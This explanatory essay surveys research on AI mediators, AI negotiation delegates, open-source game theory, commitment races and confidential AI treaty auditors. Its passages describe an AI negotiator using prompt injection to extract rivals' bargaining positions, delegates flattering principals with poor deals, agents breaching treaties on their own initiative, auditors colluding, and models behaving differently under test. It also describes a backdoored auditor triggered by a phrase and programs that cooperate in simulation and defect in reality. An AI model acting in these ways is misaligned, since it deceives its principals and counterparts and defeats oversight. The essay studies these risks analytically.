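The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). In a study of 5,734 people, participants wrote their opinions on a social or political issue, and the system drafted a statement meant to express the group's common ground. They criticised the draft and the system revised it. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's in 56% of cases. Groups were less divided after the AI's mediation, but not after unmediated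 discussion. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the system also took seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

But nobody in these groups had to give anything up. Endorsing a well-written statement is much easier than conceding territory or market share, and participants had little reason to misstate their views.

Later experiments with more at stake produced weaker results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided a total of $7,200 in real donations among charities. Each group had five minutes to talk, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence over where the money went. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps partly because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion.

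Participants preferred having a facilitator anyway, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although people's shares of the conversation were no more equal. The facilitators also changed how groups divided the money. With one of them, the share that groups gave to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in groups with no facilitator. Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators unintentionally made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them in summaries of the discussion. This would be a serious problem in a negotiation between rivals, because a mediator could tilt the terms towards one side without anyone intending it, and the parties might still trust it.

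Hale and Gratch tested mediation in the jersey dispute. The 164 sellers were real people, and an AI system always played the angry customer. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had none. Someone walked out in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The AI mediator did behave differently from the human mediators. It proposed a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, against 7% for the humans, and sellers' messages were less negative after it spoke. Marginal evidence also suggested that it helped the two sides find more valuable deals when their priorities differed most. The human mediators were novices, so the experiment doesn't show how AI compares with a professional. Every mediator could also see both sides' stated priorities, which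 the sellers had a financial incentive to report truthfully. The experiment therefore tested whether AI is good at calming people down and spotting trades, but not whether it can get the parties to reveal their priorities, which is the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite identified.

Other recent work is further from real conflict. *SoCRATES* (2026) tests AI mediators on disputes in which AI agents play all the parties. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compares an AI system with a human mediator at preparing people to negotiate a dispute between roommates. It focuses on the stage before the two sides meet, when a mediator learns what each wants. The AI writes a report that a person can check.

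### Contests between AI delegates

This kind of mediation still requires people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the limit on AI mediation and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Its success would depend on how well the representatives negotiate.

The largest test so far, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), used Axelrod's tournament format. It invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an AI negotiator. Every negotiator met every other one, in about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer. All the negotiators ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini.

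Negotiators instructed to be warm closed more deals, and in the lease and job talks they earned more points overall, but they got less from each deal than colder negotiators did. Dominant negotiators got more from each deal, but the deals were worth less to the two sides combined. Very few people can be both very warm and very dominant, but AI agents can do it reliably, according to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026).

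The negotiator that claimed the most value for itself cheated. Following its instructions, it hid commands in its messages that made rival agents reveal their bargaining positions, a technique called prompt injection. It then pressed them for more whenever they offered less than they were privately willing to give. Its opponents rated negotiating with it among the worst experiences in the contest. The overall winner prepared at length before each negotiation and had safeguards to keep its preparation secret. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked near the top for the value it created, the share it claimed and the satisfaction of its opponents.

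A seller that used prompt injection to extract the buyer's true value could demand just under that amount as a final offer. Every worthwhile sale would then go through, but the buyer would gain almost nothing. Leaks can make deals more common, but a government that expects a leak will not tell its delegate how far it is prepared to go. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist yet.

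### Unequal and unfaithful delegates

Every negotiator in the contest used the same model, so the differences between them came from what people had written. The person who wrote the prompt-injection strategy worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations. Real rivals would differ in their models and computing budgets as well as their expertise. Forethought expects these tools to favour wealthy users by default, because complex negotiations could use a lot of computing power. A government that suspects its AI delegate is weaker than its rival's may prefer slow talks between diplomats.

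A delegate may also fail to pursue its own principal's interests. Forethought describes this as an unsolved problem and gives the example of a system that aims to please its principal in the short term. Such a delegate might present a poor deal as a good one. Asking users whether they are satisfied would not reveal this, since participants in the charity experiment liked facilitators that had not helped them agree.

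Some AI delegates may be too aggressive or too accommodating to negotiate well. UNIAN's *Моделі ШІ можуть допомогти Україні та РФ укласти мирну угоду*, which reports on an article in The Economist, quotes the Stanford researcher Jacquelyn Schneider on crisis simulations in which Meta's Llama model chose force 45% of the time, while other models were too accommodating. A foreign ministry that picked one of these models would also be choosing a negotiating stance, perhaps without knowing it. An overly accommodating delegate would close more deals, but its principal might refuse to ratify them.

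### How diplomats use AI so far

Companies already use automated negotiators with their suppliers. Walmart began doing so in 2022 for contracts too small and numerous for its staff to renegotiate one by one. Diplomats have been more cautious. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, built a simulator with the war in Ukraine in mind, using 374 peace agreements. Users enter their priorities, and it drafts a deal and estimates how acceptable each provision would be to the main parties. UNIAN quotes Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty for the United States, as enthusiastic about AI's potential in security talks.

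An AI's estimate of which deals both sides would accept is only a guess about what each side has concealed, and a rival that knows about the tool can make misleading public statements to skew the estimate. *TradeWar* (2026) tests AI agents in anonymised, simplified trade negotiations and cautions against drawing policy recommendations from them.

In late November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's envoy, said that AI certainly helps to prepare for negotiations, for example by drafting a diplomatic agreement and then suggesting how the text could better reflect Russia's position. Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* notes that he did not say whether he had done this in talks with the United States about Ukraine. UNIAN's *Спецпосланець РФ зізнався, що використовує ШІ під час підготовки до мирних переговорів* reports that he does use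 AI to prepare proposals. Using AI this way strengthens one side's case. If both sides do it, each will arrive with better arguments but won't know any more about what the other would accept.

Most other uses are clerical. Investor.bg's *АІ може да анализира кризи, но не можа да договаря мир*, a version of a Bloomberg column, reports that the US State Department uses AI to translate and summarise documents and Singapore's foreign minister has built a searchable archive of his own speeches and papers. Its example closest to mediation is from Libya, where the United Nations used a platform called Remesh in late 2020 to gather and analyse the views of thousands of citizens during the peace process. The column adds that no serious diplomat would trust an AI system to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine.

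Forethought also expects diplomacy to adopt these tools more slowly than business, and suggests practising on small matters such as the office thermostat. Participants at a retreat held by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, recommended moving from low-stakes to high-stakes uses as the tools prove effective. Such trials can show whether a mediator is competent and pleasant to deal with, but they are a poor test of whether rivals will tell it the truth, because colleagues arguing over a thermostat have little to gain by lying.

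## Can AI systems make promises that a rival can believe?

Rivals that have found a deal they both like still face the commitment problem. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a person's promise that "I will cooperate if you do" gives little assurance, because nobody can inspect the speaker's intentions and the speaker can change them afterwards. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as tying oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty, and calls it credible when others believe it. A computer program can sometimes make a more credible commitment than a person can, because it follows its code and a rival can read that code in advance.

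The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz turned this into a theory in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In the games he describes, each player submits a program instead of a move, and the programs can read one another before they choose. The programs are in program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others kept theirs. Researchers now call the study of such games open-source game theory.

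### Three programs for a single round

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's program is identical and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two copies cooperate and get 3 each. If B submits anything else, A's copy defects, and B gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching programs, so cooperation is stable in a single round, even without a court to enforce it or future dealings between the players.

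Tennenholtz proved that similar programs can support any outcome that players could reach by choosing their moves, possibly at random, so long as each gets at least what it could guarantee alone. In this game that guarantee is 1. Two identical programs could therefore have A cooperate half the time and B cooperate every time, which gives A an average of 4 and B 1.5. B would still not deviate, because deviating earns 1, so reading code can make an unfair deal stable.

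The exact-copy program is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Two governments using such programs would therefore have to agree on every character of the code.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) offers a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. No program can exploit FairBot if the proof system never proves anything false. It is less obvious what FairBot does against a copy of itself, since each copy seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate.

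FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates with a copy of itself. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If a proof of P existed, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The proof system can prove this implication from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, both copies find it, and both cooperate.

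Real programs cannot search for proofs forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that looks only at proofs up to a set length. It still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. The paper also puts the theory into Lean, software that checks proofs.

FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it could safely take 5 from them. PrudentBot, from the same 2014 paper, avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. More seriously, both defect against a willing partner whenever they cannot find the proofs they require. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), proof-based cooperation has worked only for programs written in a special-purpose logical language, and verifying an arbitrary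 program written by an adversary is hopeless in practice. In a 2013 tournament where programs of any kind could read one another's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) uses simulation instead of proof. Its program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Without ε, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If ε is 5%, each program in the chain has a 5% chance of cooperating without simulating further, so the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. Each earlier program then copies that cooperation.

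A program that always defects against this one gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. With these payoffs, no other program can do better than 3 as long as ε is at most a third. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the method breaks down in larger groups. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average and the total grows exponentially. A program that could tell when it was being simulated could also exploit the method by cooperating in the simulation and defecting in reality.

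| Program | Against its exact copy | Against its copy with a comment added | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's program | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program, ε = 5% | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects 95% of the time |

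Rivals can cooperate even if they choose different approaches. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) shows that his program and a proof-based one cooperate with each other, and that neither player gains by switching to another program.

### Language models that read and write strategies

Language models can judge what a program will probably do without proving it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which is much weaker than current models, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84% of the time with every name scrambled.

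Even that accuracy might be enough to deter defection when the stakes are moderate. Suppose a reader recognises every cooperative program but mistakes 12% of defectors for cooperators. A defector then averages 1.48, while a cooperator averages 3. But if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 25 instead of 5, the defector averages 3.88 and does better than the cooperator. The benchmark programs were also not written to fool a reader, whereas a rival's might be.

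Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs over ten rounds, and each time it could see its opponent's previous program. They told some agents to avoid deception and others to use it. The deceptive agents wrote feints and looked for weaknesses, but scored little better than their opponents. In simulated evolution on the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both.

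These results are weaker evidence about program equilibrium than they seem. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which only requires remembering past moves.

Glass replaced code with plain English. Players wrote strategies, and a language model decided whether each one would split a sum of money with another player or keep it all. Among nine strategies, the winner shared only with those that would share with it. The one that always kept everything came last, and the one that always shared came second to last. Plain English solves the problem of the added comment, because rewording a strategy doesn't change its meaning, but the language model can misread it. And when two strategies each say "share if the other would share with me", the text is consistent with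 both sharing and with both refusing.

Rivals will rarely show each other everything. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs with only partial information about their opponents, such as answers to a few test questions. More transparency made more cooperation possible, and simulated evolution also led to more cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a danger, because AI systems assigned to check one another could collude.

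Readable programs are only one way to bind agents. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, and that contracts and mediators were the most effective ways to get them to cooperate.

### What a real promise needs

The theory assumes that the program a rival reads is the one that will act. For a real-world promise to be believable, the rival must be able to see in advance how the promiser will act, confirm that what it saw is what is running, and be sure that no owner can replace or override it. The table applies these requirements to a neural network, a company and a state.

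| | Can a rival read its conduct? | Can a rival confirm what is running? | Can its owner override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | A rival can copy the weights and run tests, but cannot read off what the network will do in every case | Yes, if trusted hardware identifies the model | Yes, by retraining it, changing its instructions or switching it off |
| Company | A rival can read its contracts and sometimes its bylaws, but not what managers privately intend | Partly, through audits and court disclosure | Yes, but courts can make a breach expensive |
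| Sovereign state | A rival can read its laws and treaties, but not secret orders | Partly, if it allows inspections | Yes, and no higher authority can stop it |

Unlike Tennenholtz's program, a neural network has no short text to inspect. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and tests cover only the situations that the tester thinks of. One way round this is to control the network's actions. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an AI agent can act only through a checker, and must attach to each action a proof that it respects the contract. The example is an AI travel agent that may spend up to 2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7, and share personal details only with the consulate. The checker blocks any action whose proof fails. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so nobody has to understand or trust the agent.

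This works for a spending limit, but a treaty's demand for "good faith" would be much harder to write in logic. The checker also cannot stop anything that bypasses it, so a government could use it for its travel agent but not for its spies.

Attestation, in which hardware gives cryptographic evidence of exactly which program it is running, meets the second requirement. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes how processors with a sealed region can give this evidence remotely. Attestation is also part of confidential computing, in which a machine runs a program on data that its operator cannot read. But attestation shows only what one machine is doing, so a rival could run the promised program on that machine and a different program on another.

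The hardest problem is that the company or state using an AI system can override it. A company that gives a system authority to honour a contract can still shut it down, but the other party can then sue, whereas nobody can make a state pay compensation for shutting down its own system.

### Deposits and sealed programs

A promiser can put something valuable out of its own reach, so that an override would mean losing it. On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, a program can hold both parties' deposits and return them only if both comply. The program does the same job as the court in the earlier example. In a single round with a temptation of 5, a deposit of 4 is enough to deter cheating if the program detects half of all breaches. With a temptation of 25, the deposit has to be 44, almost fifteen times what either side gets from cooperating.

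The program also has to detect the breach. It can check payments on its own ledger, but it needs an outside source to report a hidden missile, and both sides must trust that source. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) surveys systems that record checks of AI agents' work on a shared ledger, where other programs can read them. Those records are unreliable if the original checks were flawed.

Sealed programs can also make promises that people cannot prove they have kept, such as a promise to forget. *Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses one-time programs, which run once and then provably delete their secrets. A government could tell such a program its lowest acceptable price, knowing that the program would delete the number if the talks failed. That would make it less risky to be honest with a mediator, although a government could still gain by naming a false price.

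### AI systems that carry out treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, proposes that states deploy AI agents that obey their government except where an order would breach a designated treaty. If AI agents come to do much of a state's military, economic and intelligence work, controlling them would control much of what the state does, and rivals might then accept less intrusive inspections. The article suggests that a leading state could use such agents to lock in a promise to share the benefits of AI. Without them, a weaker state would expect the leader to drop the promise once it was far ahead. This is the commitment problem that Fearon describes when power shifts between states.

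The proposal would also help governments that already intend to comply with a treaty. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, but a loyal AI agent with no legal constraints might do neither. It might even break the treaty on its own initiative to benefit its government, and a rival would then have little reason to believe the government if it denied ordering the breach.

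But a state could deploy other agents without the constraint, or give the job to people. Its rivals would have to verify every agent it used, so they would still have a monitoring problem. Two agents might also read an ambiguous clause differently. The article considers having them apply existing international rules for interpreting treaties, or setting up a special tribunal.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) suggests that states with conflicting values could agree on a compromise, jointly design AI systems to pursue it, and give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. The systems would punish a breach by anyone, so a state could not get around the agreement by using other agents.

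They argue that such an institution could last for millions of years once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It could store copies of itself all over the world and consult unaltered copies of the original system whenever a new problem arose. If the goals of some copies changed, the copies could vote on decisions. If each of five copies independently made the wrong decision 1% of the time, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. Voting would not correct a flaw in the original training, because all five copies would share it.

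Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss what is feasible and don't claim that it is likely. They also say that nobody yet knows how to make an AI system pursue exactly the goals its designers intend. Even if that problem were solved, the transition would be difficult. Each state would worry that the other had secretly trained the system to favour its own side, and whichever disarmed first would be vulnerable until the other followed. The states would therefore need to trust each other while they were still setting up the system meant to replace that trust.

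### Threats and the race to commit

Devices that make promises believable also make threats believable. Suppose Fearon's two parties are dividing $100, and each expects to get $30 from a fight. If A threatens to fight unless it gets $69, B can ignore the threat, because A would rather accept $50 than fight. But if A installs a program that automatically starts the fight when B refuses, B will give in, because it gets $31 by giving in and $30 by fighting.

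B can install the same program. If both do, their demands add up to $138 and they fight.

| | B bargains normally | B installs the program |
|---|---|---|
| A bargains normally | $50, $50 | $31, $69 |
| A installs the program | $69, $31 | $30, $30 |

If neither can see the other's choice, A does better by installing the program unless it thinks B is more than 95% likely to install one too. When both reason this way, in equilibrium each installs it with 95% probability, so they fight about 90% of the time.

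The race to commit first is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, observes that the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each wants to do it early. He argues that agents who care only about future consequences are especially vulnerable, because they will threaten anyone who might yield and will yield to any credible threat. They also have a reason to commit before thinking carefully, since a rival that learns of the commitment has to adjust to it.

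Kokotajlo gives several reasons why advanced AI could make this worse. An AI system might bind itself permanently by changing its own code, which people cannot do, and others could more easily verify that it had done so. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people are, and may worry less about their reputations.

Even commitments made in self-defence can conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, B can use at most $50, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution, a well-known rule, maximises the product of their gains and gives each $50. Another rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A receives about $67 and B about $33. If A insists on the second rule and B on the first, their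 demands add up to about $117, and each treats the other as the bully.

Something similar happened on a small scale in Glass's tournament. One strategy did not share with any strategy that shared with exploiters, and another did not share with any that would take from an unconditionally generous player. Both shared with their own copies and with the overall winner, but they took from each other.

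Kokotajlo called his claims vaguely stated and weakly held, and was not certain the problem is big. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, partly because most people deal with the same neighbours repeatedly. Repeated dealings protect states less, and the commitment race matters most when a threat could settle a rivalry permanently.

### Can rivals avoid the race?

A party can commit never to give in to threats. If B's program rejects anything below $50 and A knows this, A's threat would only start a fight worth $30, so A has no reason to make it. But B has to commit before A does, so this strategy is also part of the race to commit first. The commitment also works badly if A honestly believes it deserves $55.

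A gentler program would refuse unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose A and B each think they deserve $55, so B thinks A should get $45, but A proposes to keep $55. If B accepts slightly less than 60% of the time, A's expected payoff is just under $45 (0.6 × $55 + 0.4 × $30), so A gains nothing by asking for more than B considers fair. They now fight about 40% of the time instead of always. If each thinks it deserves $67, the same rule has B accept only about 8% of the time, so the method does little to prevent fights when the disagreement is large.

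*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post, originally argued that a superintelligent system could escape a commitment race by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Its author then found a possibly fatal flaw, and now claims only that the solution stops a small overlap between commitments from escalating into a disaster.

Another remedy is to reduce the damage when bargaining fails. Two rivals could instruct their AI delegates to bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but to settle any breakdown with a simulated war whose result both accept. In the $100 example, a breakdown would then be worth $50 to each on average instead of $30. Game theorists call a change like this a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave nobody worse off. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises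 whose breach the other side could detect afterwards.

The guarantee holds only if the delegates bargain as they would if the war were real. A delegate may make bolder demands when the war will only be simulated, and if only one side's delegate does so, the other side could end up worse off. The loser must also accept the result of the simulated war, and it may refuse because it still has its army.

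Finally, rivals could keep their commitments reversible so that they can correct mistakes. Kokotajlo has a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She might have been seriously harmed if she had been able to bind herself to that threat. But a government that can cancel its AI system's commitments to correct a mistake can also cancel a promise when it would gain by breaking it. Time limits partly address this problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could begin with enough stability to last a few decades and add more as its members grew confident in its aims. Members would still have those decades to prepare for the possibility that it lapsed.

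## Could an AI inspector check a rival without exposing its secrets?

Deposits and automatic penalties work only if somebody notices a breach, and a state that keeps its promises may still have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the international inspectors who came to confirm this. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. A thorough inspection had to include the palaces where he lived, because they were large enough to hide weapons work. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was backing plots against him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still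 had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman model a state that could secretly arm and a rival that wants to check. The rival needs enough access to make cheating likely to fail. But inspectors also learn where bases are and how well the state defends them. If they learn too much, the rival would rather attack than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the least access that deters cheating is less than the most access that is safe to grant.

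Fearon's two parties each get $50 at peace and expect $30 from a fight. Suppose q, the detection probability, equals the share of military sites inspectors may visit, and visiting every site would raise the inspecting side's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Attacking is then worth $30 plus $40 times the share visited, which exceeds the $50 from peace once inspectors visit more than half the sites.

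As calculated earlier, a temptation payoff of 5 requires a q of at least 0.11 when d = 0.9, so opening anywhere from 11% to 50% of sites would work. A temptation of 15 requires a q of 0.67, so no share is both sufficient and safe. But if seeing every site raised the inspecting side's chances only to 60%, an attack would never be worth more than $40 and the state could open everything. Coe and Vaynman prove more generally that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

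Rivals have sometimes avoided the trade-off by limiting only what they could watch from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly stocked its military was. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on nuclear missiles. After satellites made silos easy to count, a similar negotiation succeeded.

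AI that sorts satellite images or sensor readings faster than human analysts would also raise q without letting anyone in, but it can't find what the sensors miss. The missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union banned in the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night and escape the satellites. The two countries therefore needed inspections, but both had rejected an American proposal for visits "anytime, anywhere" as too revealing. American negotiators instead proposed a sensor at the exit of a single factory. It would show whether each departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others.

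### What an AI auditor would do

An AI auditor would extend the idea behind that sensor to questions that no simple instrument can answer. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, give the example of a regulator who wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data insecurely. The two agree on an AI model, its instructions and the permitted answers. The model reads the company's code, and only a "yes" or a "no" comes out. Forethought describes a fuller audit with a written report. Between two governments, a combination of the two proposals might work like this:

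1. The governments agree on the auditor, the records it will read and the exact questions. One might be whether any of twelve named factories built a missile with a range above 500 kilometres this year.
2. A sealed computer loads the auditor, and each government checks that it has loaded the agreed version.
3. The inspected government sends its records in encrypted form. The auditor reads all of them and asks for any that seem to be missing.
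4. Both governments receive the answers, along with the auditor's assessment of whether it had full access and whether anyone tried to mislead it.
5. The computer erases the records and everything the auditor learned from them. Nobody can do that to a human evaluator who has spent months inside a company.

The governments have to agree on the questions in advance because even one-word answers can reveal a great deal. A rival free to ask any yes-or-no question could halve the search area each time, and so locate a missile hidden in a country of 10 million square kilometres to within a ten-metre square in 37 questions.

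Longer answers create another risk, since a cleverly worded question can make a model repeat or paraphrase what it has read. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype to prevent this. They trained the model to resist such questions and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites any that reveals a secret. Every answer takes the same time to produce, so an observer learns nothing from the delay. When the system searches a database, it reads every record in a fixed order to hide which ones were relevant.

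Duddu and He report negligible leakage, and the model's scores on general tests fell by less than six percentage points. But their system had a list of the sensitive items to protect. A defence ministry might not know which seemingly harmless details would help an attacker. A filter that removes too much could also remove the evidence of a violation.

### Confidential computing and attestation

The inspected government also needs assurance that the computer will not copy its records for the rival, which confidential computing is meant to provide. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When a sealed program starts, the chip creates a separate,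 temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the program holds in memory. The machine's operator sees only scrambled data, and the key disappears when the program stops.

Attestation shows which program is inside the machine. As the software loads, the machine computes a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The chip signs these fingerprints together with a random number that the checking government has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old signature as a new one. Each government rebuilds the agreed software from its source code, computes the fingerprints and sends its records only if they match the signed ones. This strictness made Tennenholtz's exact-copy program fragile, but here it is useful because it reveals any unannounced change.

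A sealed program could still send the records out if someone wrote it to do so. Both governments therefore have to read the code, and the operating system must block remote logins. If one side wants to keep part of its code secret, that part can be limited to a list of basic operations that cannot transmit anything.

### The pilots so far

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tested the approach with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that they ran GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes, of which the computer needed only 71 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on the computation and approving it, even though everyone was on the same call. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind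 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither organisation had real secrets at stake.

In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran a test involving real secrets. It evaluated Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions about hazards such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test on harmful content there. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. If Google had seen the questions, a later model might have been trained on them, making its scores meaningless.

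Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system, and the attestation relied on Google's own services. Google also owned both the model and the cloud that ran the test. Cheating would usually require help from both the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer, but this protects evaluators less when the cloud provider is the company under test. AVERI accepted these limits, but a hostile government probably could not.

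AVERI's staff judged the AI models' answers themselves in these pilots, so the pilots give little evidence of how well an AI would do as the inspector. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design closer to that role, in which an AI system assesses applications for public grants inside attested hardware. It notes that Microsoft already runs language models in sealed machines and publishes a checkable list of the approved models, software and instructions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this technology suits checks on a single chip better than the training of a frontier model, which matters if the inspector has to check AI development itself.

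### Forged records

Attestation proves which program read the files, but not that the files are true. A government could show the inspector a false set of records, or leave the banned missile out of every record. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) warn in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that an AI system could behave differently during tests, as the software in Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests.

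Hashes offer a partial defence. If a factory published a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its records every month, the auditor could later confirm that nobody had altered them since. To deceive the auditor, the factory would have to lie from the start and keep its payrolls, fuel purchases and delivery notes consistent. An AI auditor that reads everything is more likely to find a contradiction than a human team that samples a few boxes, but a rival could use AI to write consistent forgeries. Forethought suggests building prototype auditors that try to detect whether they are in a real or counterfeit environment, and measuring how often they succeed. It considers confidential monitoring technologically difficult because the most useful versions need very high reliability, and suggests starting with legal, financial and supply-chain audits.

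### Who trained the auditor, and who made the chip?

Whoever trains the auditor could teach it to answer "no" whenever a certain harmless-looking phrase appears in the files. An open model, whose weights both sides can examine, makes this harder to hide, but Shumailov and colleagues point out that anyone with a copy can search offline for inputs that fool it. A cheating government could test forged files on its own copy and revise them until they passed.

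One option is for the inspecting side to supply the AI auditor and keep the model secret. If the auditor can only output "yes" or "no", a rigged one can leak very little in each audit. But it can still falsely report a violation, and the inspected state could not examine the model.

The hardware raises similar doubts. Confidential computing assumes that the operator and the chip manufacturer will not conspire, but a government may be able to compel both to do so. AVERI's test ran on chips from the American companies Intel and Nvidia, and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an American company's certificate on an inspection of Chinese missile factories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats untrusted suppliers as a severe security challenge. Its research agenda includes open chip designs, methods for checking a scanned chip against its published design, and small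 computing clusters that both sides guard together. An operator might also learn secrets by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Duddu and He do not test such attacks.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip. It proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing anything about the private data that went in. In principle, a government could prove that the agreed auditor had read the records matching its published fingerprints and had answered "no". But running large models under cryptographic protection is extremely slow. Duddu and He cite times of hundreds of seconds for each token (a word or part of a word). An annual audit could tolerate more delay than a chatbot can, but not that much for every token in millions of pages.

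### What an alarm means

Even an honest auditor reading genuine records will make mistakes. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of cheating, and the auditor catches 90% of cheats but wrongly accuses 10% of honest states. In 1,000 such audits, the auditor flags 45 of the 50 cheats and 95 of the 950 honest states, so only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, are correct. The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

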